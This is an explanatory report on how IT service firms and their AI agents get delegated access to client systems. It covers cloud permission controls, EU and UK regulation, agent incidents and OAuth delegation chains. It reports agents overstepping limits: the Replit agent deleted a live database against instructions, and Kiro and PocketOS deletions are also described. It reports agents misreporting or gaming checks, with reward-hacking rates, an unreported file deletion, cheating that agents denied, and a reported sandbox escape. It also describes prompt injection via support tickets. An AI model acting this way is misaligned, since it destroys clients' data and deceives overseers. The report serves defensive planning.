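After the attacks of 2020 and 2021, cloud companies gave clients finer control over what a contractor could do, and EU and UK lawmakers began to regulate the contractors themselves. The new controls suited a technician who signs in under her own name, does a job and signs out, but some of them worked poorly for AI agents.

### Microsoft's narrower permissions

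Service firms used to manage a client's Microsoft tenant through delegated administrative privileges (DAP), the blanket grant that intruders exploited in 2021. According to Microsoft, the grant took effect when a reseller set up a new customer relationship. A hospital that bought email licences through a firm could therefore give that firm control of its whole tenant as part of the purchase.

The replacement is granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP). According to Microsoft's *Introduction to granular delegated admin privileges (GDAP)*, it follows the principle of least privilege, which means a firm gets only the permissions its work needs. The firm asks the client for particular roles over a set period, and the client must explicitly approve the request. Microsoft says an unanswered request expires after 90 days. Once the client approves, the firm assigns the roles to groups of its own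 staff. The hospital could let the firm's help desk reset passwords without letting it change security settings.

A GDAP relationship can last up to two years, so a firm may still hold a role long after finishing the job that required it. The client has a better chance of noticing this than under DAP, because GDAP records more of the firm's activity for both parties. DAP kept no detailed log of when a firm used its delegated rights, according to US Cloud, a company that sells support for Microsoft products.

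### Administrator rights for a few hours

Just-in-time elevation limits how long a role is active. A technician's account normally has no special rights. She requests a role when a job comes up, gives a reason, and loses the role after a few hours. The firm can also require a colleague to approve each request. If she needs administrator rights for two hours a week, her account has them about 1% of the time. With standing access, a thief who stole her password could use those rights at any time.

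Firms can combine the two controls. The client's GDAP grant limits what the firm can do, and Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management tool lets a technician activate part of that access for one task.

### Amazon's roles and external IDs

In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a client could give a contractor an access key, which works like a long-lasting password for a program. A thief who copied the key could use it until someone cancelled it. AWS's *SEC03-BP09 Share resources securely with a third party* (2023) advises against giving such keys to outside companies and recommends cross-account roles instead. The client creates a role in its own account, lists what the role may do, and allows the contractor's account to use it. When the contractor needs access, it asks AWS for temporary credentials for the role.

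A role can still expose the client to a confused deputy. AWS illustrates this with Example Corp, which monitors cloud spending for many customers. Suppose the hospital has given Example Corp a role. An attacker also becomes a customer and, when asked which role to use, enters the identifier of the hospital's role, which is not a secret. Example Corp has permission to use that role, so AWS lets it in, and Example Corp shows the attacker the hospital's data.

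An external ID prevents this. Example Corp gives each customer a unique ID, and the hospital sets its role to accept only requests that carry the hospital's ID. When the attacker gives Example Corp the identifier of the hospital's role, Example Corp sends the attacker's ID with the request, and AWS refuses it. The method fails if customers can choose their own IDs, because the attacker could then choose the hospital's. It also fails if the role works without the correct ID. AWS therefore tells contractors to test each role without the correct ID and, if it works, not to store the role's identifier until the customer has fixed the problem.

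### The joint advisory of May 2022

If a firm uses one administrator password for every client, anyone who steals it can get into all of their systems. With a separate account for each client, a stolen password opens only one client's systems, unless the thief gets into the firm's password store.

*Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022) recommends separate credentials, among other measures, and sets tasks for both providers and customers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote the advisory, also known as AA22-131A, with Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and American agencies.

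| Subject | Service firm | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Record activity on the systems it uses to deliver the service | Monitor its own systems, and see when the firm connects and what it does |
| Sign-in | Use multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone) on every account that can reach a client | Require this in the contract |
| Permissions | Avoid administrator rights by default | Keep the firm's accounts out of internal administrator groups, and limit them to the systems the firm manages |
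| Credentials | Never reuse administrator credentials across clients | Require this in the contract |
| Backups | Keep encrypted offline copies, with the keys stored separately | Require backups that meet its recovery needs |
| Suppliers | Manage the risks that its own suppliers create for clients | Understand the risks from the firm's vendors and subcontractors |

The contract should also state how and when the firm will report incidents, including suspected ones on its own network. The firm should explain which services the client is not buying, since a hospital, for example, might otherwise assume that maintenance includes watching for intruders.

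The advisory recommends that contractors and clients keep their most important logs for at least six months, although that would have been too short for the SolarWinds compromise. The agencies also warned that clients can forget to disable a contractor's accounts when the contract ends.

None of this advice is binding. A small client may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and a client that does get them may have to sue the firm to enforce them.

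### Rules with a regulator behind them

NIS2, a 2022 EU cybersecurity directive, regulates service firms directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms. It reaches most of their contractors through terms the financial firms must put in their contracts. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would place service firms under a regulator. The table gives the original EU deadlines.

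| Rule | Who must act | Reporting deadlines | Can the client pass its duty on? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Medium and large service firms, and many clients in sectors such as health and energy | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report a month later | No. A regulated client must still manage the risks from its suppliers | Applicable since October 2024, through national laws |
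| DORA | Financial firms | For a major incident, first report within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of learning of it, with later reports to follow | It can pay a contractor to file reports but remains fully responsible | Applicable since January 2025 |
| UK bill | Medium and large service firms | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 hours, then notice to affected clients | No. The firm's new duties would not replace those of a regulated client | Still before Parliament |

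Because NIS2 is a directive, each member state had to write it into national law. Many were late, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, adopted in October 2024, is more detailed and applies directly to service firms and several other kinds of digital company. It requires them, among other things, to limit the scope and duration of outsiders' access to their systems and to keep a register of access rights.

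An agent's mistake can count as an incident under NIS2 even without an attacker, because the definition covers any event that compromises the availability or integrity of data. A service firm must report the mistake only if it is severe enough. One test in the 2024 regulation is whether the incident could cost the firm more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. This counts the firm's losses, not the client's, so deleting the hospital's records might not meet it. A separate test is considerable damage to someone's health, which the deletion could cause if it delayed treatment.

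Under DORA, a bank's contract with a service firm must describe the service, state whether the firm may subcontract critical work, and require the firm to help during an incident. If the work supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank and its regulator the right to inspect and audit the firm. A bank can use these terms to find out whether an agent vendor is involved. European supervisors also oversee some large technology suppliers directly, and they named the first 19 in November 2025.

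### The British bill

The UK government acknowledges that no current law regulates the cyber security of managed services in Britain. The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would cover firms that manage clients' computer systems on a continuing basis by connecting to them, on site or remotely. To be in scope, a firm must have at least 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet above €10 million, according to the bill's *Explanatory Notes* (UK Parliament, 2025). The government expects the bill to cover about 500 to 1,000 of these firms, according to SCL's *UK Cybersecurity Reform*.

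These firms would have to take proportionate measures to protect the systems their services rely on and report significant incidents to the Information Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, even if no service had yet stopped. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), a firm would notify affected clients only after sending its full report. The hospital might therefore wait three days or more for the statutory notice, so a contract requiring a faster warning would still be useful.

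The companies behind an agent might escape regulation. The government's guidance excludes companies that only sell software as a product, although a vendor that hosts its agent might qualify as a cloud provider. The regulator could designate a vendor as a critical supplier if an incident there could disrupt regulated services and significantly affect the economy or daily life. But it can designate only companies that deal directly with a regulated organization, so it could not designate a model developer that sold only to an unregulated vendor.

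The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* had its third reading in the House of Commons on 16 June 2026 (UK Parliament, 2025). Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the House of Lords defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of hostile foreign powers. A Lords committee said in November that the bill would set a useful baseline but was limited in scope. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

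Even if the bill passes, ministers must make secondary legislation before the duties take effect. That legislation will also define a significant incident, and firms will then have three months to register. For now, a British hospital has to rely mainly on its contract.

### How widely firms adopted the controls

There is little public evidence on adoption. FireMon's *Advanced Techniques for Defending AWS ExternalID and Cross-Account AssumeRole Access* reports that the security company Praetorian examined 90 vendors and found that 37% had not implemented external IDs correctly. The vendors sold cloud security products, so service firms with less expertise may have done worse. The survey probably predates the Kaseya attack and does not show whether practice has improved since.

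For some partner firms that had not switched to GDAP, Microsoft automatically created a GDAP relationship with eight default roles and removed the old blanket grant after 30 days. This ended those firms' unlimited access, but the default roles did not reflect the work each firm did for each client. A count of firms that had moved to GDAP would therefore overstate how many had limited their access to what they needed.

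GDAP governs access to Microsoft's cloud services, and external IDs govern access to AWS accounts. Neither restricts remote management software on a client's own machines, and the Kaseya attackers reached their victims through software of this kind.

### What the reforms assumed about the technician

The 2022 advisory tells organizations to disable accounts when staff leave or change jobs. An agent does not leave or change jobs, so nothing prompts the client to review its account, even though the vendor may replace the model behind it several times a year. The agencies also advise clients to disable a firm's accounts when they are not in active use, but an agent that watches for alerts is always using its account.

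Multifactor authentication has a similar weakness. A technician can confirm a sign-in on her phone, but an agent using an application identity cannot. The firm needs a different safeguard for the agent, such as credentials that work only from a particular machine. If it exempts the agent instead, its most active account may have the weakest sign-in check.

Just-in-time elevation works best when requests are occasional and a colleague is available to review them. An agent may need administrator rights dozens of times a night. If the firm approves these requests automatically, the log records a time and a stated reason, but nobody checks whether the request makes sense. A short access window also protects less against software than against a person, because software works faster. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, a small fraction of a two-hour window.

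The EU's 2024 regulation requires service firms to link each user's identity to a single person. It also calls for unique identities for systems, so an agent could have its own account. But if the firm lets the agent impersonate a technician, or lets several agents share one account, the log will not show who or what made a change.

External IDs still work with an agent, as long as conventional software selects the ID. Suppose the firm instead gives the agent every client's role and external ID and lets it choose. An attacker who is also a client could plant an instruction in a support ticket that leads the agent to use the hospital's role and ID. The pair would be correct, so AWS would grant access. The firm can avoid this by starting a separate session for each client and giving the agent only that client's credentials.

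## How agents took over maintenance work in 2025 and 2026, and how they fail

By 2026, software vendors were selling service firms AI agents that sort support requests, look up client machines and respond to attacks. Public evidence is strongest for the first two uses. There is much less evidence of how often agents change a client's systems with nobody watching, although several products now allow it.

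### What service firms hand over

Agents usually start by sorting support requests, called tickets. In April 2026 Kaseya, whose VSA software attackers used to spread ransomware in 2021, introduced an agent that works unattended. It reads each ticket, works out the type of problem and its urgency, and sends the ticket to a suitable technician. According to MSP Channel's *Kaseya unveils the 'first Agentic IT Management Platform'*, customers with one of Kaseya's ticketing packages could use the agent immediately, and agents for IT operations and security would follow. A sorting mistake usually causes a delay, for instance when a ticket about a failed backup waits in the wrong queue.

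Kaseya said in its announcement that, beyond sorting, its platform carries out actions and checks the results, while competitors' products hand a recommendation to a technician. But a Kaseya executive told ChannelE2E that its agents would "eventually" act on their own across the platform, so much of this was still a plan.

Whether a product acts or only makes suggestions matters more to a client than whether it uses AI. MSP Success' *Kaseya Connect Ushers in a New Era for MSPs* (2026) describes another Kaseya feature, which collects information about a faulty machine before a technician starts work. The technician still decides what to do. The security company WatchGuard (2026) launched an agent called Rai that responds to threats across many clients' systems, and advertised it as a move from assistance to "autonomous execution". Responding to a threat can mean disconnecting a machine, so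 a false alarm could delay test results if the machine runs a hospital's laboratory system.

Service firms can also connect a general-purpose AI model to the remote management software they already have, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for letting models use other programs. One connection can cover every client. In an example from N-able, which makes such software, a technician asks how many devices the firm manages and the model answers 42 "across all your customers". In *N-central MCP Server*, Kelly announced a connector, built by an N-able engineer for the company's N-central product, that lets a model manage and automate the software as well as report on it.

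Some connectors have built-in limits. N-able's *N-sight AI Connect MCP Server* has no command for listing every device, so the model has to query one site at a time. It also blocks certain repeated requests for 30 seconds, in case the model gets stuck in a loop. These limits reduce the load on large accounts, but they would not stop a harmful command that the model sent only once.

Agents could also install patches through the same connections, since remote management software commonly does this. MCPBundles' *NinjaOne RMM* connects AI models to NinjaOne, a product that manages patches and automates tasks for many clients. MCPBundles is not affiliated with NinjaOne, and it saves the user's access for later sessions. A service firm that signs up therefore adds another company to the delegation chain, and its clients may never know that company is involved.

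Account changes, such as password resets, are risky because the person asking may be an impostor. Eric Peterson of the security company Barracuda warned service firms in October 2026 that an attacker who successfully poses as a customer can get in through the help desk (Martin, Fairfield and Millward, 2026, *6 MSP Expert Takes For Supporting, Protecting Clients*). An agent that resets passwords has to judge who is asking, just as help desk staff do. Peterson advised firms to verify callers and remove standing administrator rights, which would help whether people or agents handle the requests.

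### Surveys and observed use

Survey figures are weak evidence that agents are established in maintenance. Carroll (2026), in *The managed service category nobody's named. Yet*, cites a McKinsey survey in which 62% of organizations were at least experimenting with agents and 23% were deploying and scaling them. The survey covered organizations in general, and an experiment may never touch a live system. N-able claims that its assistant speeds up IT work by up to 70%. Security Point Break (2026), in *N-able Pushes UEM into AI Operations with MCP Server, Assistant*, expected that figure to depend on how much access customers grant.

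In *Now Available*, a discussion on a user forum run by Syncro, another maker of remote management software, a participant shared an AI answer about real client machines. The answer listed several that had not reported for more than a year and suggested checking them before trying to restart them. Another participant pointed out that the interface could run a script on a chosen machine, but said they could not find a way to list the available scripts. These people were using AI to look things up and were considering letting it act. A few forum posts cannot show how many firms have gone further.

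### Stolen access: the Drift tokens

Attackers can misuse an agent's access even when the agent does nothing wrong. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat program for business websites. Drift's customers had connected it to their tenants at Salesforce, a cloud service for sales and support records. The tokens stayed valid whether or not anyone was chatting.

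Google's threat researchers found that from about 8 to 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to copy records from many companies' Salesforce tenants. The attackers then searched the records for passwords and cloud access keys, which could give access to other systems. Google estimated that more than 700 organizations might be affected. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

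Drift did sales and support work rather than maintenance, but a service firm's agent often has the same kind of standing access. Salesforce received valid tokens from a program its customers had approved, much as Microsoft's cloud received valid sign-ins from resellers in 2021. A more careful AI model would have made no difference, but shorter-lived or more tightly bound tokens might have helped. The next section describes how these tokens work.

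### Mistakes within valid permission: Replit and Kiro

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts programming tools. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his approval, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

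Lemkin's instruction did not change what the agent's account could do, so the database accepted the deletion. Separating the databases restricts what the account can do.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to an AWS system in December 2025. The agent reportedly deleted and recreated its working environment. This led to a 13-hour interruption, in one region of China, to a service that shows customers their cloud costs. The engineer's permissions were broader than expected, and Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change.

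Both accounts can be true. Narrower access would have stopped anyone from deleting the environment, but an engineer with the same access might not have chosen to delete it. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to blame the settings. Whether a loss is blamed on the settings or the agent can affect who pays for it, which a later section covers.

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 followed the same pattern. Martin and colleagues reported that Saurabh Sandhir, chief executive of Kipling Secure, told a service-firm conference that the agent had wrongly guessed that a staging volume was isolated from the live system. In all three cases, the agent worked for the organization that had chosen it. A client whose service firm supplies the agent may have less chance to notice that the agent's permissions are too broad.

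### Redirection by the text an agent reads

Prompt injection, such as an instruction planted in a support ticket, lets an outsider misuse an agent's valid access without stealing a token. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that a tool's output can also carry instructions, because it goes back to the model as text. It recommends filtering and checking incoming text but describes such controls as a partial remedy.

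The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent is able to do. An agent that only sorts tickets will probably put a ticket in the wrong queue. If the same agent can also run scripts on client machines, a stranger's ticket may get it to run a command with administrator rights. A service firm can reduce this risk by giving the two jobs to separate agents and having a person approve anything that passes between them.

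An attacker can also keep trying. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI models, held a public contest with Britain's AI Security Institute in which people attacked agents built on 22 models. They made 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The contest offered prizes that rewarded skilled attackers, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the figure illustrates the effect of repetition better than it measures today's risk.

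### How often agents exceed their task

Agents also take steps that nobody, including an attacker, asked for. One form of this is reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on a task while defeating the task's purpose. For example, an agent might clear a disk-space alert by deleting live records.

In December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

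| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario that closely resembles the hospital's, Gray Swan asked an agent to free space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

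The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

A service firm cannot choose a model on this score alone, because Google's newest models cheated more often than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting prompt injection. Of the models Faisal names, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the worst at resisting it, with a score of 94.3%, which is apparently the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. The client also has to ask which model the agent vendor uses and whether the vendor will tell the client when the model changes.

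Agents behaved similarly in other tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An agent's employer may therefore be unable to assume that harm will stay inside the systems it gave the agent access to.

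### Why these are not rates for ordinary maintenance

A service firm can't predict its failures by multiplying its number of nightly tickets by 0.8% or 62.8%. Testers build scenarios to reveal cheating, so they include an opportunity to cheat. For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) planted detectable shortcuts in command-line and coding tasks so that software could reliably record when an agent used one. A routine patch may offer no comparable shortcut, and the true rate for that task would then be lower. A client's system can also contain hazards that no tester imagined, such as an unlabelled volume that holds the only copy of the client's records.

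Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest warning, but the warnings made four models cheat more. A service firm that forbids shortcuts may therefore get fewer of them, but it would have to test its own model to find out.

Measured rates also depend on how hard the testers look. Kouremetis notes that the US standards institute NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of its logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because the models, tasks and definitions differed. NIST also warned that its numbers covered only what its current tool detected, that the tool could have missed cases, and that the numbers were not an absolute claim about any model.

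Agents can also pick up cheating from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Even after an AI reviewer rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that had seen the cheat also cheated. A bad shortcut might spread the same way in a service firm whose agents consult one another's past work, so the firm should remove rejected fixes from the shared record instead of just marking them as wrong. Vaid's agents worked on problems with automated checks, and nobody has shown the same spread among agents maintaining clients' systems.

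Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as involving destructive actions and rated 121 as severe. The collection shows that destructive mistakes happen outside laboratories, but it can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody has verified the individual reports or knows how many tasks went well, and people rarely post about successful ones.

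### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the source of the earlier patching agent example. It groups agents' risks under five headings, most of which have parallels in the cases above.

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity. Drift's tokens and the excess permissions at AWS belong here.
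- **Design and configuration:** the organization sets the agent up badly, for example by checking its permissions once at start-up and never again.
- **Behavior:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. In the agencies' example, an agent told to keep a server running turns off security updates because they require restarts.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools, each of which accepts the last one's output.
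- **Accountability:** the records do not show which part of the system caused an action, or why.

The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, this advice would exclude much of what service firms do, because installing software on a client's server requires administrator rights. It would also rule out deleting a hospital's storage volume, though it might allow agents to sort tickets that contain nothing sensitive.

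The document allows some riskier work but recommends that a person approve actions where a mistake would do serious harm, including resetting systems and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. That would have mattered at the hospital, where the agent treated what it was deleting as a leftover copy and would have had no reason to ask.

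The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can publish third-party tools under names resembling legitimate ones, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A compromised component can be very hard to detect because agents show so little of how they work. The agencies recommend that organizations keep a register of trusted components and a list of approved tools and versions, and recheck them regularly. They also ask buyers to consult guidance on software bills of materials, which list a product's parts.

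These measures suit an organization that runs its own agent. In maintenance work, the whole agent is a third-party component to the client, and the service firm may not be able to inspect it either. A hospital can add the service firm's agent to its own register, but the guidance is not binding, so the vendor can refuse to disclose the agent's model and tools.

### The case for using agents anyway

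Technicians also make mistakes, and slow repairs cause problems too. Kaseya estimates that skilled technicians spend 20–30% of their time organizing problems instead of solving them. In Help Net Security's *Kaseya agentic IT management unifies data and automates ticketing, security and backups* (2026), Koos Ligtenberg, a manager at the service firm Advisor ICT, said that his firm miscategorizes 20–30% of its tickets. Based on early testing, he expected Kaseya's agent to eliminate up to 80% of those errors. An 80% reduction would lower the error rate to between 4% and 6%. His forecast appeared in Kaseya's publicity and concerns ticket sorting, not repairs.

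Speed matters most when attackers are also fast. In GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, Kevin Walsh, a director at the US federal auditor GAO, argues that defenders will have to use agents because attackers do. After the Kaseya attack, one firm had to rebuild the systems of about 120 clients. Agents could have worked on many of them at once, provided someone checked the results. Agent makers' figures do not show whether agents would have repaired those systems more reliably than technicians. Finding out would require giving both the same faults and measuring the damage they caused as well as the time they took.

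Suppose an agent saves ten minutes of staff time on each alert, and a wrongly deleted volume takes 500 hours to rebuild. One such deletion in every 3,000 alerts would cancel out the time saved, even before counting the harm to patients. A tester would need about 9,000 runs without a wrongful deletion to be 95% confident that the rate was lower than that, and the runs would have to resemble the firm's real work. If a protected backup cut the recovery to five hours, the break-even rate would rise to one deletion in every 30 alerts.

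## How delegated authority is carried from one company to another

The tokens stolen from Drift in August 2025 were OAuth tokens. Many cloud services use the OAuth standard to give one company's program access to another company's system. It works best with one person, one program and one service. Contract maintenance puts a service firm and an agent vendor between the hospital and the program, and engineers are still working out how a token should carry authority through all of them.

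### What an OAuth token does

OAuth lets a person give a scheduling program access to her work calendar without giving it her password, as she might otherwise have to. The program sends her to a server that the calendar company trusts, where she signs in, sees which permissions the program requests and approves them. The server then gives the program an access token limited to those permissions, and the program presents the token whenever it reads the calendar. This server is the issuer, which OAuth's documents call the authorization server.

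Agents use OAuth too. Booth and colleagues note in their concept paper for NIST that OAuth is the main way to authorize agents in the Model Context Protocol, which links models to other programs.

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A method called DPoP ties a token to a private key that the program keeps. The program signs each request with that key, and the service rejects a token without a matching signature. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, DPoP can reduce the harm from many token thefts. DPoP would have protected Drift's customers only if the thieves could not also reach the keys. In September NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

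### Trading one token for another

A program that holds a token for one service often needs to call a second service on behalf of the same person. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, January 2020) describes how the program can ask an issuer to exchange its token for a new one.

Suppose the hospital's storage administrator signs in to the service firm's support portal and asks for more disk space. The portal gives the job to the AI agent, which needs a token identifying both itself and the person it acts for. The agent sends an issuer a subject token, which identifies the administrator, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. It also specifies the system and permissions it needs. The issuer checks both tokens, applies its own rules and returns a new token.

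The actor token is optional. Even if the agent sends one, the issuer may return a token that identifies only the administrator, which would be impersonation. A firm can follow RFC 8693 without providing tokens that identify the agent, so a hospital that wants its logs to show the agent has to ask for them.

With delegation, the hospital's storage server might receive a token with these contents:

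```
{
  "iss": "hospital-issuer",
  "aud": "hospital-storage",
  "exp": 1796220900,
  "sub": "storage-administrator",
  "scope": "volumes:read snapshots:delete",
  "act": {
    "sub": "storage-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "firm-support-portal" }
  }
}
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| "iss" | The hospital's issuer produced the token |
| "aud" | Only the hospital's storage server should accept it |
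| "exp" | It expires at 14:15 UTC on 2 December 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970 |
| "sub" | The subject, on whose behalf the agent is working, is the storage administrator |
| "scope" | The agent may read volumes and delete snapshots (saved copies of a volume) |
| Outer "act" | The AI agent is acting now |
| Inner "act" | The firm's support portal acted before it and passed the job on |

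The issuer signs the token, so the storage server can detect any later change.

Under RFC 8693, the server should base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, who is named in the outer "act". *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier actors, named in the inner "act", are included for information only. Suppose the hospital wants to accept jobs that come through the firm's own portal and refuse those that come through a subcontractor's. The token may show which portal was used, but a server that follows the standard will not refuse the request on that basis.

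A token can also give an agent more access than it needs, because each permission in it applies at every system the token covers. If the agent requests a single token to read the backup server and delete snapshots on the storage server, it can also delete snapshots on the backup server. Requesting a separate token for each server would avoid this. Jones and colleagues advise programs to limit how many systems they name in one request, mainly because issuers are more likely to refuse broad requests.

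The issuer should also check which program is making the request. Otherwise, anyone who steals a token from one service can trade it for tokens that give access to others. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, which makes access harder to withdraw.

### Crossing from the service firm to the hospital

The hospital's storage server trusts the hospital's issuer and has no reason to accept a token from the firm's. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, describe a way to carry the request across that boundary. The hospital must first agree to trust the firm's issuer, typically by recording the public key that verifies the firm's signatures. The afternoon's job then proceeds in six steps:

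1. The agent finds the hospital's issuer, for instance from an address that the firm has stored.
2. The agent sends its current token to the firm's issuer and asks for a grant addressed to the hospital's issuer. A grant is a signed statement that the agent can trade for a token but cannot use on the storage server.
3. The firm's issuer checks that the requested permissions do not exceed those of the agent's current token. It should also check that this agent is entitled to use that token. It then signs the grant.
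4. The agent presents the grant to the hospital's issuer.
5. The hospital's issuer verifies the firm's signature and checks that the grant is addressed to it. It must refuse if it cannot identify the subject, here the administrator. It also applies the hospital's own policy, and if the request passes, it issues a local token.
6. The agent presents the local token to the storage server.

In the specification's examples, the grant and the local token each last 60 seconds.

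The hospital's main protection is its own policy check. The hospital's issuer can refuse every grant from the firm once the contract ends, and can withhold permission to delete live volumes regardless of what the firm has signed. GDAP similarly lets the client decide which roles a firm receives in Microsoft's cloud.

The firm's signature proves only that its issuer signed the request. An intruder who stole the signing key could produce a grant in any administrator's name, much as the SolarWinds intruders forged sign-ins. The hospital can limit the damage by accepting only a few named subjects and permissions from that firm.

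Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend addressing each grant to a single issuer. If the firm addressed one grant to both the hospital's issuer and a school's, someone in control of the hospital's issuer could present it to the school's. They also suggest making grants short-lived, limiting each to one use and requiring the agent to identify itself, in case a thief tries to use a copied grant.

They also advise the hospital's issuer not to give the agent a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a program trades for new access tokens. Without one, the agent has to return to the firm's issuer when its grant expires, and the firm can then refuse to renew the agent's access.

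Each issuer may add, change or remove information on the way. Sometimes an issuer has to change it, because the portal may identify the administrator by her email address while the hospital uses a staff number. Removing details can also protect privacy. In one of the specification's examples, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not her account type. The same freedom lets a service firm leave out the name of its agent vendor.

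The specification does not define a format for this information, so the two companies have to agree on what each permission means. If "cleanup" covers only temporary files at the firm but any unattached volume at the hospital, the hospital could lose its patient records even though every signature is valid.

If the agent runs on its vendor's servers and the vendor has its own issuer, the request crosses two company boundaries, and the same procedure happens at each. The hospital verifies only the firm's signature, and its only information about the vendor is what the firm's issuer passes on.

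By December 2026 this method had passed its technical reviews. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, had approved the July text by August, and the text was then awaiting a final edit before publication. Specifications rarely change in substance at that stage, so companies can already implement it. But neither company benefits until both the firm's issuer and the hospital's support the method.

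### Two proposals for recording the whole path

Engineers from several companies have proposed additions to the "act" claim (a "claim" is an item of information in a token). Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, argue that the claim records who took part but not the limits that applied at each step. The hospital's token shows only the agent's final permissions. If the portal was allowed to delete temporary files and the agent ended up able to delete snapshots, the token would not show where the extra permission came from. The issuer also compiles the list of actors without confirmation from the program that delegated the job.

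One proposal is to carry delegated authority in a list of signed records, one for each handover. Each record identifies the delegating party, the receiving party and the time. It can also include the permissions, a policy that software can enforce, a plain-language summary and a reference to the original human approval. Each handover can only keep or narrow the permissions, a rule called attenuation. The issuer must sign every record, and the delegating agent should too.

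If the hospital requires both signatures, an intruder who controls only the issuer cannot forge a handover. But the agent's signature is only recommended, and a hospital that accepts records without it still has to trust the issuer. Even a complete record shows only which keys approved the handover. An agent that followed an instruction planted in a support ticket would produce an equally valid signature.

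Prasad and colleagues, who work at Oracle, JPMorgan Chase and two other companies, start from a different gap. RFC 8693 permits a nested list of actors but sets no common rules for extending, passing on or checking the list across several token exchanges. For instance, it does not specify whether a program that exchanges tokens twice should appear in the list once or twice. Two companies can follow the standard and still be unable to interpret each other's lists.

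The actor-chain proposal offers two kinds of proof. In its "declared" form, recipients rely on the issuer's account of the path. In its "verified" form, each actor signs its own step, and a fingerprint ties each new record to the earlier ones, so a later change to an early step would be detectable. A company joins the chain only when it acts toward the next company, not when it merely receives a token.

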